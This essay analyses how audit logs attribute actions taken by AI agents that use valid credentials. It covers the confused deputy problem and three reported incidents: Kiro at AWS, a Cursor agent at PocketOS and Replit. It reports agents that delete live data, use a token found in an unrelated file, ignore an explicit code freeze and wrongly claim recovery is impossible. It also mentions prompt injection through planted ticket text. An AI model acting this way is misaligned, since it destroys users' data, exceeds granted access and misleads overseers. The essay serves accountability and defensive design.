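# Attribution and accountability when software agents act under valid credentials

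## What an audit trail is meant to prove

A software agent is a program built on an AI model that chooses its own steps towards a goal and carries them out with tools such as a database connection, a mailbox or a payment service. To use these tools, the agent needs a credential, which is a password, key or token that a system accepts as proof of who is asking. A token is sent with each request and is usually limited in time and permissions. Often the credential belongs to the person who assigned the task. The agent can then do serious damage without breaking into anything, because the credential is genuine and its permissions cover the action. Afterwards, the organisation has to find out which person, program or piece of text caused the damage and who is accountable for it, usually starting with the audit log.

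The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines an audit log in its security glossary as a chronological record of system activities, including accesses and operations over a given period. Some specialists reserve "audit trail" for the full history of an event, pieced together from several logs. *Audit Trails*, a chapter of NIST's introductory handbook on computer security, uses the two terms interchangeably, as is common. According to the chapter, an event record should generally include the time, the user ID, the program or command that started the event, and the result. Managers can use such records to hold individuals accountable, and technical staff can use them to reconstruct a failure, detect an intruder or diagnose a fault.

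### The basic terms

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorisation determines what that party may do. NIST's *Glossary* for digital identity defines authentication as a process in which a claimant proves possession and control of an authenticator, such as a password or hardware key, that belongs to a particular account. It defines authorisation as a decision to grant access, which software typically makes by evaluating the requester's attributes. The glossary covers only human beings, since a "subject" in it is a natural person. A broader NIST definition refers to verifying "a user, process, or device", which leaves room for service accounts, which belong to programs rather than people. Under either definition, a request can pass both checks without anyone asking what it is for.

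Non-repudiation, a more ambitious idea, means that a party cannot credibly deny an action afterwards. IEEE's explainer *Non-repudiation* adds that the evidence must satisfy a third party who was absent and trusts neither side. Definitions differ on what the evidence should establish. Some of those listed under NIST's *non-repudiation* concern whether data came from whoever possessed a private key, the secret number used to create a digital signature. Others concern whether a given individual took a particular action, such as approving information or sending a message. A valid signature shows that some computer had the key when it computed the signature. Concluding that a particular person was at that computer requires a further assumption, and concluding that she meant to sign that document requires a stronger one.

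Security writing also often confuses attribution, accountability and liability. Attribution means establishing which person, program or input caused an action. Accountability means having to explain the action and bear consequences for it, and liability is accountability that a court or regulator can enforce. Most of the definitions of "accountability" that NIST has collected describe attribution, the ability to trace an entity's actions uniquely to that entity. Another on the same list instead makes an individual "answerable to proper authority" for the loss or misuse of equipment. Accountability can come before attribution, as when a shop owes a refund to a customer overcharged by a faulty till before anybody has traced the fault.

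### From credential to person to choice

When an auditor reads a user ID in a log and questions the employee behind it, the auditor relies on a three-step inference: the credential identifies an account, the account identifies a person, and that person chose the act.

Security engineers have long known that the link between account and person is weak, because passwords leak and colleagues share accounts. NIST warns in its handbook that audit trails associate events with a "perceived user", meaning the user ID, and that if someone impersonates the user, the trail establishes what happened but not who did it. Second factors and hardware keys exist largely to strengthen the link between account and person.

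The step from person to choice gets less attention because people at keyboards usually choose their own actions. Someone who types a command to delete a file has chosen both the command and the file. She may have misread the name or followed a bad order, but she used her own judgement and can explain what she did. NIST argues that audit trails act as a deterrent because users who know their actions are logged are less likely to try to get round the rules. This works only if the users choose the logged actions. Cross-site request forgery is an exception. In this attack, which NIST describes in its digital identity glossary, a customer with an open session at her bank clicks a malicious link in an email and unintentionally authorises a large transfer. Engineers treat this as a flaw to fix, and auditors continue to presume that customers chose their transfers.

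The inference from a logged action to a person's choice is less direct when the action comes from a fixed script (a file of commands that a computer runs as written), but it still holds. A script that purges old records every night runs under a service account, with nobody at the keyboard. But a person chose what it would delete when they wrote it, and anyone with access could have read it before it ran. If it deletes the wrong records, an investigator can open the file, find the condition that selected them and ask its author about it.

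Audit guidance allows for programs that act on a person's behalf. The National Computer Security Center's *A Guide to Understanding Audit in Trusted Systems* (1987), a US defence publication, calls for audit data detailed enough to trace an event to the individual or process that acted "or on whose behalf the actions were taken". The current federal control on non-repudiation, as reproduced in FedRAMP's *Audit and Accountability* for cloud suppliers to the US government, likewise covers both an individual and a "process acting on behalf of an individual". For a script, it makes little difference whether an auditor names the person or the process, because the script does what its author wrote.

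When an agent runs a command with an employee's genuine token, the command can be traced to her, because the account is hers and she started the agent. But she did not choose that particular command. The model produced it during the run from her request, the agent's standing instructions and whatever the agent had read by then, and another run might produce a different one. Nobody could have reviewed the command in advance, as a colleague reviews a script, unless the agent had stopped to show it to someone.

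According to NIST's handbook, audit analysis can often distinguish operator error, in which the system may have performed exactly as instructed, from system error, such as a fault in poorly tested replacement code. A harmful act by a software agent doesn't fit well in either category. The database that received the command performed exactly as instructed, but the employee whose ID appears in the log didn't give that instruction, and there may be no defective code to find.

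NIST treats the auditing and non-repudiation of AI agents as unsettled. In February 2026 it published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), and asked for comments on these and other topics in the announcement (NIST, 2026). It has since released a summary of the replies and still takes feedback on a rolling basis, according to its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) observes that recent research addresses who has permission to act, but that tracing who caused an outcome across several agents remains largely an open problem.

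### Three meanings of "the agent did what it was told"

When someone says after an incident that the agent only did what it was told, they may mean that it followed an instruction, stayed within the permissions its operators had given it, or served the purpose of the person who asked. Any of these can be true while the other two are false.

Suppose an employee tells an agent to delete an old backup folder to free disk space for a product demonstration. The agent lacks permission, so it deletes the folder using an administrator's password it found in a text file. The agent followed its instruction, but it bypassed the limits on its access and deleted files that the demonstration turns out to need.

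Suppose an agent has permission to send mail from a company address, and a manager asks it to draft a reply to a complaint for her to check. The agent sends the reply immediately, to the wrong customer. It ignored her instruction and defeated the purpose of the request, but it acted within its permissions.

A consultant asks an agent to book the nine o'clock train so that she reaches a client on time. The railway has cancelled that train, so the agent books the eight o'clock and pays with a colleague's card, whose number it found in an old email. She arrives on time, but she had not asked for the eight o'clock train and nobody had authorized the payment.

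An ordinary audit log helps mainly with permissions, and even there it can mislead. In the backup example, it would show a successful deletion by an administrator. If the instruction survives, it is in the agent trace, which records the instructions, inputs, model outputs, tool calls and results of the agent's run. The purpose may be known only to the person who asked. Nian and colleagues prove that if a record lacks a field that a rule depends on, nobody can decide from the record whether the agent complied, however many events it contains. Their result concerns machine-checkable rules, such as one requiring the user's approval before a certain tool is used. Purpose is even harder to check, since few logs have a field for it.

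### The confused deputy

A related problem arose long before AI models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, was in a directory called SYSX. Users could name a file to receive optional debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the programming language and wrote them to a file in SYSX, so the staff gave it a "home files license", which let it write in its own directory. The billing file was in SYSX too. A user who had learned that file's name gave it as the destination for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had the license, and the billing information was lost.

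Hardy asks "Who is to blame?" and finds no easy answer. The code that wrote the output was correct when its programmers wrote it, but became wrong when the staff later added the licence. He considers the obvious repairs and finds fault with each. The compiler could refuse to write outside the user's directory, but users have good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse to write to the billing file by name, but SYSX held other sensitive files. He concludes that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who invoked it and the licence, and no way to specify which to use for a given write. He calls such a program a "confused deputy", meaning one that someone leads to misuse authority it legitimately holds.

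Tymshare's first remedy was a system call that let a program switch between its two authorities, but some applications soon turned out to need more than two. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to write to it. To make the program write to the billing file, the user would have had to give it a capability for that file, which he did not have.

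Like the compiler, an agent serves several parties at once. It may hold an employee's token while it works through text from customers, colleagues and web pages, and the system that receives its request can check the token but not who wanted the request made. The compiler treated the user's file name only as a file name, so the user could change where the output went but nothing else about what the compiler did. An agent receives both its instructions and its working material as text, so an outsider who can put text in front of it may be able to change the task itself. This is called prompt injection, in which the agent follows text in its working material as if it were an instruction. The outsider doesn't need an account on the system and never has to start the agent.

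An agent with only one master can also go wrong by misjudging what that master wanted. Hardy's analysis does not cover this case, and capabilities are of limited help. If a person gives the agent a capability for each record it may delete, all the other records are protected, but she has had to pick the records herself, which may well be the work she wanted the agent to do.

### The deletion case

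In a hypothetical case, an engineer asks an agent to remove inactive test accounts. The agent uses her database token, which is valid and permits deletion, and deletes 3,000 accounts, 1,200 of which belong to live customers. Organisations have reported real incidents in which the access was also valid.

The database's audit log accurately records the time of each deletion, the engineer's user ID, the command and the result, but three different sequences of events would leave the same entries.

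In one history, the cause is the agent's own interpretation of "inactive". The engineer meant test accounts that her team no longer used. The agent used some other criterion, perhaps the date of the last login, that matched customers who had been away for a while.

In another case, someone planted text in a ticket, a written request in the team's tracking system. The text called for a wider deletion. The agent read the ticket while working and followed the text as if the engineer had written it.

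Or perhaps the agent understood the request well enough, but a setting pointed it to the live database instead of the test copy the engineer expected it to use.

In all three cases, the agent stayed within its permissions but defeated the engineer's purpose. With the wrong setting it followed her instruction, and with the planted ticket it followed a stranger's. When it applied its own reading of "inactive", it is debatable whether it followed an instruction, because she used the word but didn't set the criterion. The planted ticket is closest to Hardy's story, because an outsider uses authority that the agent holds for someone else. The wrong setting resembles the licence that Tymshare's staff added to a compiler that had worked correctly until then, while the agent's own reading has no counterpart at Tymshare.

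Different people may also be responsible in each history. If the request was loosely worded, an investigator might turn to the engineer who made it, or to the developer (the organisation that built the model or the agent product) over how the agent handles an ambiguous word. If the ticket contained planted text, the investigator would look for whoever planted it, and perhaps turn to the deployer (the organisation that put the agent to work and set its permissions) for letting it act on tickets that outsiders could write. If the cause was the setting, the investigator would look for whoever last changed it. To tell these histories apart, the investigator would need the agent trace, the text of the ticket as it stood that day and the setting's change history. The database's audit log contains none of these.

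## Incidents in which the access was valid

In three incidents that became public between July 2025 and April 2026, an agent deleted live data or took down a live service using access that the receiving system accepted as valid. None of the parties has blamed an intruder or text planted by an outsider. They agree on much of what happened but dispute the cause. Most of the evidence comes from parties with a stake in that dispute: a company defending its own product, a founder who had lost his customers' bookings and called a lawyer, and an investor posting about his experiment as it ran. The incidents became public only because two customers wrote about them online and some Amazon employees talked to a newspaper, so they can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

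### AWS and Kiro, December 2025

In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, let Amazon's own coding agent, Kiro, change a system that customers use. The Financial Times reported the episode in February 2026, citing four unnamed people familiar with it, and The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the newspaper's account. The sources described the task only as "certain changes". It may have been a repair, because a senior AWS employee said of this outage and another that the engineers had let the agent "resolve an issue without intervention".

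According to the Financial Times, AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer who ran them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers also didn't need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require for such a change. Amazon instead blames a misconfigured role (a named set of permissions that a person or program takes on to do a job), and it told the newspaper that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Amazon's statements don't specify whether the role belonged to the engineer or to Kiro. On either account, AWS's own controls allowed the change.

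The newspaper's sources said Kiro selected "delete and recreate the environment" as the best course. An environment is the set of servers, settings and data on which a service runs. Engineers often clear a fault in a test system by deleting and rebuilding it, because the interruption doesn't matter there. In a live system, customers lose the service until the rebuild finishes.

The interruption lasted 13 hours, according to the Financial Times. Amazon calls it brief but doesn't give a length. In its published reply, the company says the interruption affected only AWS Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking spending on AWS, in one of its 39 geographic regions. An AWS spokesperson told The Decoder that the region was in mainland China. Amazon also says that it received no customer inquiries about the interruption and that its computing, storage and database services were unaffected.

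Amazon's explanation is "user error", which is more defensible than it sounds. Amazon says that the same issue could have occurred with any developer tool or with manual action. If the engineer had typed the deletion command by hand, the role would still have allowed it, and customers would have lost the same service. If somebody had configured the role correctly, AWS would have refused the deletion even if Kiro had made the same plan. Amazon's staff could also have checked the role beforehand, but not the plan, which Kiro came up with during the run. The mandatory peer review that AWS has since introduced for production access (access to live systems) is consistent with Amazon's explanation, because it can stop a bad change whether a person or an agent proposed it.

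*AWS Outage Was 'Not AI' Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* (CRN, 2026) also reports AWS's statement that users configure which actions Kiro can take and that by default it requests authorisation before taking any action. Somebody therefore either approved the deletion or had decided to let Kiro proceed without asking. Amazon hasn't told the public which of these happened. The difference matters a good deal for attribution, because an engineer who reads "delete" and approves it has chosen the deletion, whereas one who switched off the prompts a week earlier has only chosen to trust the agent.

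A person holding that role could have deleted the environment, as Amazon argues, but an engineer asked to fix a fault in a live service might well have tried something less drastic first. Amazon says it has seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools, but it offers no figures, and a single incident couldn't settle a question about rates. The company also told the Financial Times that the involvement of AI tools was a coincidence, which goes further than its argument supports. The role may have made the damage possible, but if the newspaper's sources are right, the plan to delete the environment came from Kiro.

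"User error" also leaves it unclear who the user was. The engineer who ran Kiro may not have configured the role. If someone else gave the role broader permissions than expected, the mistake came before the task began, and an investigator who started from the engineer's name on the change would be looking at the wrong person. The organisation had some part in it too. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that Amazon's leadership had set a goal of 80 percent weekly use of Kiro and was tracking adoption closely.

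The Decoder argues that Amazon's claim of user error is hard to square with its adding new safeguards after the incident. This seems a little unfair, since companies add peer review because people make mistakes. But the new safeguards do suggest that Amazon found a gap in its own procedures as well as one user's mistake.

The parties also dispute whether there was a second incident. Several Amazon employees told the Financial Times about an outage involving another of the company's AI tools, Amazon Q Developer. Amazon replied publicly that the claim that a second event affected AWS is "entirely false", but The Decoder reports that the company also said the second incident did not touch a "customer facing AWS service". These statements are compatible if something happened to an internal system and Amazon doesn't count that as affecting AWS. Amazon wrote an internal report on the December interruption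 but never shared it publicly, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. Outsiders have only the accounts of four anonymous sources and a company statement.

A similar argument followed in March 2026. According to Fortune (2026), internal documents originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents" at Amazon, but the reference was removed before the staff meeting about the incidents. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI and that its cause was unrelated to AI. It said its systems had allowed a user error to have a broader impact than it should have. Whoever removed the reference may have been correcting a mistake or protecting a product, and we can't tell which from the edit alone.

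### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and customer records, and it kept its database with Railway, a cloud hosting company. On 24 April 2026, the date given in Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), a coding agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. Cursor made the agent, which ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which PocketOS's founder, Crane, posted on X the next day.

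During the task, the agent ran into what Crane calls a credential mismatch. It looked for a token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created this token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses at which PocketOS's services appear, but it worked for every operation in Railway's API, the interface through which programs send Railway requests. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, likewise says that the token had account scope, the company's broadest setting, which covers everything in a customer's account.

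The agent then sent Railway a single request to delete a volume, a unit of storage that held the live database and the volume's own backups. The request deleted both in nine seconds, by Crane's count. Railway gave users who deleted a volume through its web dashboard 48 hours to reverse the deletion, but it carried out deletion requests sent through the API immediately and without asking for confirmation.

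The deletion happened on a Friday, and on Saturday morning people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that no longer had a record of their bookings. The latest backup PocketOS could recover on its own was three months old, and Crane spent the day helping his customers reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers were missing from the restored database, but the payment company kept billing them. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the rest of the data.

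Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both said that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of the two men making contact, according to Leib (2026), *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. Railway keeps separate off-site backups in case of disaster, and Abdelwahab writes that the customer was back "with all their data". Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) says, slightly more cautiously, that the data was restored "apparently in full". Later retellings that say PocketOS permanently lost three months of data rely on Crane's first post, which he wrote before the recovery. The lasting harm was probably a weekend of emergency work and some confused accounts.

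Crane wanted readers to understand the incident "as a Cursor failure, a Railway failure, and a backup-architecture failure". Cursor had advertised guardrails against destructive actions, and PocketOS had added safety rules to the project. Railway had let one request destroy live data and had stored backups alongside the data they were meant to protect. Crane put off the question of the model's responsibility. When he asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had broken every principle it was given. Crane calls this a confession, though text a model writes afterwards is doubtful evidence of why it acted. One rule that the agent quoted against itself forbids destructive commands in git, a tool for managing versions of source code. A request to Railway's API isn't a git command, so the agent arguably broke the rule's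 spirit but not its wording.

Cooper told ABC News that the cause was a "rogue customer AI" that had a token with full permissions and called an old part of the API that lacked the 48-hour deletion delay. Abdelwahab puts less blame on the customer, saying that Railway's API authenticated the request and carried it out as it would one from any script, and that nobody had told the agent to delete a database. He writes that a suitable narrower token existed, but that Railway's token creation process "didn't make it obvious which one to pick". Railway has since added the delay to API deletions and promised to review how customers choose a token's scope.

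Only Crane's post and Railway's statements describe how Cursor's agent behaved, and both Crane and Railway had reasons to blame the agent. ABC News asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment, and Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from either company when it published its report.

Crane and Railway disagree on whether PocketOS could have limited the token. Crane says every Railway token is effectively all-powerful, because customers cannot restrict it by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab lists tokens for an account, a workspace (a team's area within the service) or a single project, and says a customer can restrict a project token to one environment. He also describes a separate method with finer permissions, designed for outside applications that act for a user. Crane was therefore wrong that no narrower token existed, but he may have been right that he couldn't get the one he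 needed, a token that could only change domains. A token restricted to the staging environment would have protected the live database if Crane didn't need it to manage the live system's domains. If he did, a project token for the live environment might, on Abdelwahab's description, still have been able to delete volumes there.

An earlier case on Railway supports the sort of argument that Amazon made about Kiro. On 13 April, eleven days before PocketOS lost its database, a customer posting as antjanlaban (2026), in *Postgress volume lost*, tried to resolve a conflict between two volumes by deleting one. He used the same API request and mistakenly picked the volume with his live data. He describes the choice as his own and doesn't mention an agent. A Railway employee replied that the API deleted immediately and permanently, and that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard. So a person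 had apparently made this mistake by hand. But he had meant to delete a volume, while nobody at PocketOS had asked for any deletion.

Of the three incidents, PocketOS most clearly shows the difference between a valid credential and a credential given for the task. If Crane's account is right, nobody gave the agent the token it used. He had made the token for managing domains and left it in a file that the agent could read. Ram Varadarajan, who runs the security vendor Acalvio, assumed otherwise when he asked in Hackread why anyone had given an agent production credentials without a circuit breaker. Railway could check that the token was genuine and that it covered the deletion, but the token did not record the purpose Crane had in mind. Hardy's compiler at Tymshare also used authority that it held for one purpose to do something else, but a user had supplied the name of the wrong file, whereas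 the PocketOS agent found both the authority and the target during its own run.

### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, an investor who founded the software business community SaaStr, spent nine days in July 2025 building an app on Replit. Users of Replit describe the software they want and an agent writes it, which is called vibe coding. According to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*, Lemkin wanted "a commercial grade app" and posted about his progress on X.

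By the ninth day he had told the agent to stop, so its task at that point, if that counts as a task, was to change nothing. Tom's Hardware, which followed his posts day by day, describes a "code and action freeze" and a written directive of "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission".

The agent's access to the data came with the platform, so it didn't need to find a credential. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a university blog post that quotes a Fast Company article on the incident, explains that Lemkin had built the app entirely on Replit and used the database within it. In an announcement carried by the aggregator PulseAugur, Replit writes that until then its apps "used a single database for both development and live customer data". An agent with permission to alter the database while building the app could therefore alter the live records too.

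During the freeze, the agent ran commands that deleted the database. Fortune (2025) describes the freeze as a measure intended to prevent changes to live systems, but it can't have been a lock on the database, since the commands went through. It was most likely an instruction to the agent that left its permissions unchanged.

The commands deleted 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles, by SaaStr's count. The agent gave Lemkin the same numbers when he questioned it. It also told him, incorrectly, that recovery was impossible. Everyone accepts that the data was deleted, but Replit recovered it, according to the Fast Company article, so the loss wasn't permanent.

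Lemkin blamed the agent and, by extension, the product. He asked on X how anyone could use Replit in production if it "ignores all orders and deletes your database". SaaStr accuses the agent of trying to conceal what it had done, and puts the word "lied" in quotation marks. The agent clearly made a false statement, but showing that it intended to deceive would take much better evidence, because a model that wrongly treated the deletion as irreversible, or simply produced a plausible answer, would have written the same thing.

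Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reports that the company began to separate development databases from production databases, so that users could try out changes without endangering live data. Replit's current documentation, *Production Databases*, describes a dedicated database for a published app's live data. Replit presents the separation as a way to make vibe coding safer, but by introducing it, the company also tacitly acknowledged that the old arrangement had let an agent's mistake reach real records.

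Some observers put more of the blame on Lemkin. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start documentation described a rollback feature, which returns an app to an earlier checkpoint and also reverses database changes. Lemkin seemed to believe the agent when it told him that it couldn't undo the deletion. Fast Company concluded that vibe coders may overestimate or misunderstand what coding agents can do. This is a fair criticism of how he responded, but it explains much less about why the database was deleted, because he had told the agent in capital letters to make no changes, and reading the documentation would hardly have made that instruction clearer.

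Most of the detail about the run comes from Lemkin's posts and the agent's replies to him. Nobody has published a full record of the run to check them against.

### The incidents compared

All three companies whose systems carried out the deletions responded by changing access or recovery: AWS required peer review, Railway delayed deletions and Replit separated its databases. These fixes are weak evidence that access was the cause, because they partly reflect what each company could change. A hosting company can alter its own API within days, but it can't retrain a customer's agent. The fixes would also have limited the damage whichever explanation was right.

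The incidents differ more in how the agent's action related to what people had asked for. Lemkin had forbidden changes. The agent at Crane's company added a deletion that its task didn't call for. At AWS, it isn't clear whether an engineer approved the plan to delete the environment or only the task that led to it. The constructed deletion case is in one respect harder to investigate than these, because the engineer did ask for a deletion, and an investigator would have no forbidden action or borrowed token to start from.

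In the table, "permitted" means that the receiving system's controls allowed the action, whatever anyone had intended.

| Incident | Was the credential valid? | Was the action permitted? | Was it requested? | Who or what was blamed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS and Kiro, December 2025 | Yes, through a role that Amazon says was misconfigured | Yes, and without a second person's approval, according to the Financial Times | Engineers asked for changes; whether anyone approved the deletion is not public | Amazon blamed user error; the newspaper's sources pointed to Kiro and the lack of intervention by engineers |
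| PocketOS, April 2026 | Yes, but Crane had made the token for managing domains | Yes, because the token covered the whole account | No | Crane blamed Cursor and Railway; Railway blamed the agent and the token's broad scope, and admitted faults in its own design |
| Replit, July 2025 | Yes, through the platform's built-in access | Yes, although Lemkin had ordered a freeze | No, he had forbidden changes | Lemkin blamed the agent and Replit; Replit apologised and changed its database design; some observers criticised Lemkin |

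## What the log shows under each way of giving an agent access

In the constructed deletion case, the agent used the engineer's own database token. Her company could instead have given it a service account shared with other agents, an identity of its own, or a token that named both the agent and the engineer. The agent could have deleted the same 3,000 accounts under any of the four arrangements, but the audit log would have contained different names. The log entries below are also constructed and simplified, and each shows one deletion.

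### A borrowed token

When the agent uses the engineer's token, the database records this:

```
14:02:07  user=engineer  command="DELETE account 20417"  result=success
```

The entry shows what happened, when, and whose permissions the database applied, but not whether an agent was involved. It would be identical if the engineer had typed the command herself. Her manager may therefore blame her for a deletion she didn't choose, and an employee who did delete the accounts could falsely blame an agent.

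The log may contain indirect signs of an agent. A person couldn't type 3,000 deletions in a few seconds, but an ordinary script could send them just as fast. Web requests also often include a "user agent" string, a short text that identifies the program making the request (the term long predates AI agents). According to *AuditLog*, Google Cloud's reference for its log entries, this information "is not authenticated", so a program can send any string.

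The problem also arises when an agent uses a web browser in which the engineer has already signed in. Agents that control visual interfaces bypass the usual authorisation controls on APIs, according to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which sets standards for online identity.

People lend agents their tokens because it's quick, since an administrator doesn't have to create another account or work out what it should be allowed to do. They also do it because the agent then has the same limits as its user. If a trainee can't open the payroll files, neither can an agent that uses her token. But an employee's permissions cover her whole job, and few tasks need all of them. The engineer in the deletion case may have to remove a live customer's account a few times a year, and the agent had that permission while it was cleaning up test data.

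### A shared service account

If several agents use one service account, the entry loses the engineer's name:

```
14:02:07  user=agents-service  command="DELETE account 20417"  result=success
```

If no employee has been using the account too, the investigator now knows that the request probably came from a program, but not which one. If five agents share the account, the investigator has to compare the time of the deletion with the records of all five to identify the agent that made it, and then find out who gave that agent its task. According to a commentary in SC Media, investigations become much harder when several agents inherit the same credentials.

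Administrators can reduce the problem by issuing a separate key to each agent. One sample entry in Google Cloud's *Example logs for service accounts* contains the names of both the service account and the key that the program used to obtain its token. That would identify the agent, as long as nobody had copied its key to another agent.

A shared account is easy to set up and keeps working when an employee leaves. It also suits an agent that runs overnight or serves a whole department, because there may be no one person whose token it should use. But the account must have every permission that any of its agents needs. An agent that only reads invoices could then delete customers, because another agent sometimes has to.

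### An identity for each agent

```
14:02:07  user=account-cleanup-agent  command="DELETE account 20417"  result=success
```

This entry leads the investigator to one agent and to whatever records the deployer kept of its runs, but it doesn't identify the engineer. Google sells a version of this arrangement called Agent Identity. Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime* explains that when an agent acts on its own authority, the logs show only the agent. If ten engineers can send the agent requests, the investigator needs another record to find out whose request it was working on.

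The main advantage of giving an agent its own identity is that an administrator can fit the permissions to the agent's work. If the agent's identity gave it access only to the test copy of the database, then in the history where a setting pointed it to the live database, the log would contain a refused request and the customers would still have their accounts. These identities can also be harder to misuse than ordinary tokens. Google Cloud's *Agent Identity overview* says that agents don't share them by default, that developers can't create long-lived keys for them, and that Google ties each access token to the agent's own certificate, so a copied token won't work elsewhere. The token that the PocketOS agent found in an unrelated file had no such protection.

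Giving each agent its own identity creates work for administrators. When a customer deletes an agent, its permissions stay in Google's access policies until an administrator removes them. A replacement agent receives a new identifier even if it has the same name, code and configuration, so an administrator must grant its permissions again. Google describes the leftover permissions as inactive, and they are probably less dangerous than those a working agent collects as people give it new tasks. Google also documents a single command that grants a role to every agent in an organisation. It suggests using the command for common permissions, such as writing logs, and granting access to sensitive data agent by agent, but a hurried administrator could easily use the command for both.

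Google derives an agent's identity from the service that hosts the agent, and a developer can update the agent's code without changing the identity. An investigator who knows which agent deleted the accounts may therefore still have to find out which version was running that afternoon.

Giving an agent its own identity may be the wrong choice when it works closely with one person. Google Cloud's *AI Agent Authenticator* calls this "problematic" for assistants in the company's Gemini Enterprise product, because they act on a user's behalf. If the assistant has broader access than its user, she may be able to use it to get something she couldn't get herself, much as the user at Tymshare overwrote the billing file through Hardy's compiler.

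### A token that names both

Security specialists distinguish delegation from impersonation. In delegation, a program acts for someone else while remaining identified as itself. In impersonation, the receiving system sees only the person for whom the program is acting, as happens with a borrowed token. If the engineer delegates her access to the agent and the database records both parties, the entry might be:

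```
14:02:07  user=engineer  agent=account-cleanup-agent  command="DELETE account 20417"  result=success
```

With delegation, the investigator can see which agent acted and whose authority it used. South argues that delegation should therefore replace impersonation, since agents now "often act indistinguishably from users". WorkOS, which sells sign-in software, supported the paper, but the advantage is visible in the log entry and doesn't depend on whose software creates the token. The large providers already offer such tokens. Microsoft, for example, puts the requesting agent in one field and the subject of the request in another.

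Whether the log records both names depends on the system the agent is accessing. If a database's log has room for only one user, the agent's name is lost, even if the token includes both names. The arrangement is also awkward for an agent that takes requests from everyone in a team's chat channel. South notes that the team's members may have different permissions, and that no popular protocol supports an agent shared in this way.

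The engineer's name in the entry shows that she, or someone using her account, allowed the agent to act for her, perhaps weeks earlier, but not that she asked for the deletion. The database would have recorded the same two names in the case with the planted ticket.

### The login identifier in Unix and Linux

System administrators had a simpler version of this problem long before AI agents. Unix has an all-powerful account called root, and administrators often shared its password. If six people knew the password and one of them deleted a file as root, the log accurately showed that root had deleted it, but this did little to identify the person.

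The `sudo` command lets each administrator log in under her own name and run a single command as root. It records her username, the command and the account it ran under. But she can also use `sudo` to open a root shell, a session in which everything she types runs as root. In its usual configuration, `sudo` then records that she opened the shell but not what she did in it.

Linux's audit system closes most of this gap with a login identifier. When the engineer logs in, Linux attaches her user number to the first process of her session, and every process that starts from it inherits the number. The effective user, whose permissions Linux applies, can change to root, but the login identifier stays the same. A constructed record, with names in place of the numbers that Linux stores, might contain:

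```
auid=engineer  euid=root  ses=14  exe=/usr/bin/rm  success=yes
```

Here `auid` is the login identifier, `euid` is the effective user and `ses` is the session. An agent that the engineer starts from her terminal also inherits her `auid`, so its actions can be traced to her session even when it uses `sudo`.

The commands that the engineer types in that session have the same identifier as the agent's. Linux's audit records also include process numbers, so an investigator who has a record of which process started which may be able to separate the two and trace the deletion to the agent's program. Even then, the audit records don't show whether the engineer dictated the exact command, the model came up with it, or the agent copied it from a ticket, because the operating system receives the same instruction to delete a file in each case.

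The identifier also stays on the machine where the engineer logged in. When the agent sends her token to a database on another machine, the database receives the token but not the session identifier, 14. An agent that starts automatically with the machine does so without a login, so Linux leaves its identifier unset.

### What the main platforms record

AWS comes closest to the Linux design. Its CloudTrail service records requests in a customer's account, and each entry has a `userIdentity` element. AWS's *CloudTrail userIdentity element* lists the types of identity it can record, including a user, an assumed role and an AWS service. None of the types is for AI agents. In the sample entry for a user called Alice, the element contains her username and account number, and the same details would appear if an agent used her key.

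When an agent uses a role, the log entry includes the role's name and a session name. The `sessionContext` field records when AWS issued the temporary credentials and whether the user had authenticated with a second factor, such as a hardware key. The second-factor value doesn't show that the user made the request herself, because an engineer could use her hardware key at nine o'clock and leave an agent working in the same session until noon.

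AWS's counterpart to the login identifier is `sourceIdentity`. It records the original user's identity when she assumes a role, and it persists if she uses that role to assume another. It appears only if an administrator has configured it. AWS's *Monitor and control actions taken with assumed roles* adds that AWS doesn't control the value, so the customer must prevent users from entering a colleague's name. CloudTrail also doesn't capture it in some cases involving AWS's own services. Despite these limits, a company could create a role for each agent and put the engineer's name in `sourceIdentity`, and the log would identify both the agent and the engineer.

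Two other CloudTrail fields are of limited use for identifying agents. `invokedBy` appears only when an AWS service makes the request. `invokedByDelegate` contains the account number of an outside supplier to whom the customer has given temporary access, whether or not that supplier runs agents.

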